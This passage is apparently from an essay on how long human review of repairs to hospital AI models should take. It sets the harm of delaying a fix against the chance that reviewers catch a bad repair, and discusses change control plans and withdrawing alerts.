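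A rough calculation shows when the critics are right. Suppose a hospital's current model has a fault that causes two extra complications a week, and reviewing the repair takes three weeks. If the repair is good, the delay causes six extra complications. If the repair is bad, it would cause 30 before anyone noticed, and reviewers have a 60% chance of catching it, so the review prevents 18 on average. The review is therefore worthwhile only if more than one repair in four is bad. Many engineering teams would make bad repairs less often than that, and for them a three-week review would do more harm than good.

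If the review is cut to three days, it is worthwhile when more than about one repair in 22 is bad. So the sensible response to the critics is to do most of the work before launch, when a team can agree on the permitted changes, the tests and the comparison data. The approver then has only a short list of results to check. Europe's exemption for planned changes and the FDA's change control plans both work this way.

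Some repairs need hardly any review. If a software fault has converted incomes from dollars to cents, engineers should correct the conversion at once, because the fix restores what reviewers already approved. Freezing updates should also never require permission. Taking a model out of use is a harder decision, since a hospital that switches off a working alert may cause the complications the alert helps prevent.

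A fast response is also less useful when the cause of the problem is uncertain. At the first hospital, a loop with no approval step would have reacted to the fall in precision by promptly withdrawing the alerts from the patients who most needed them.
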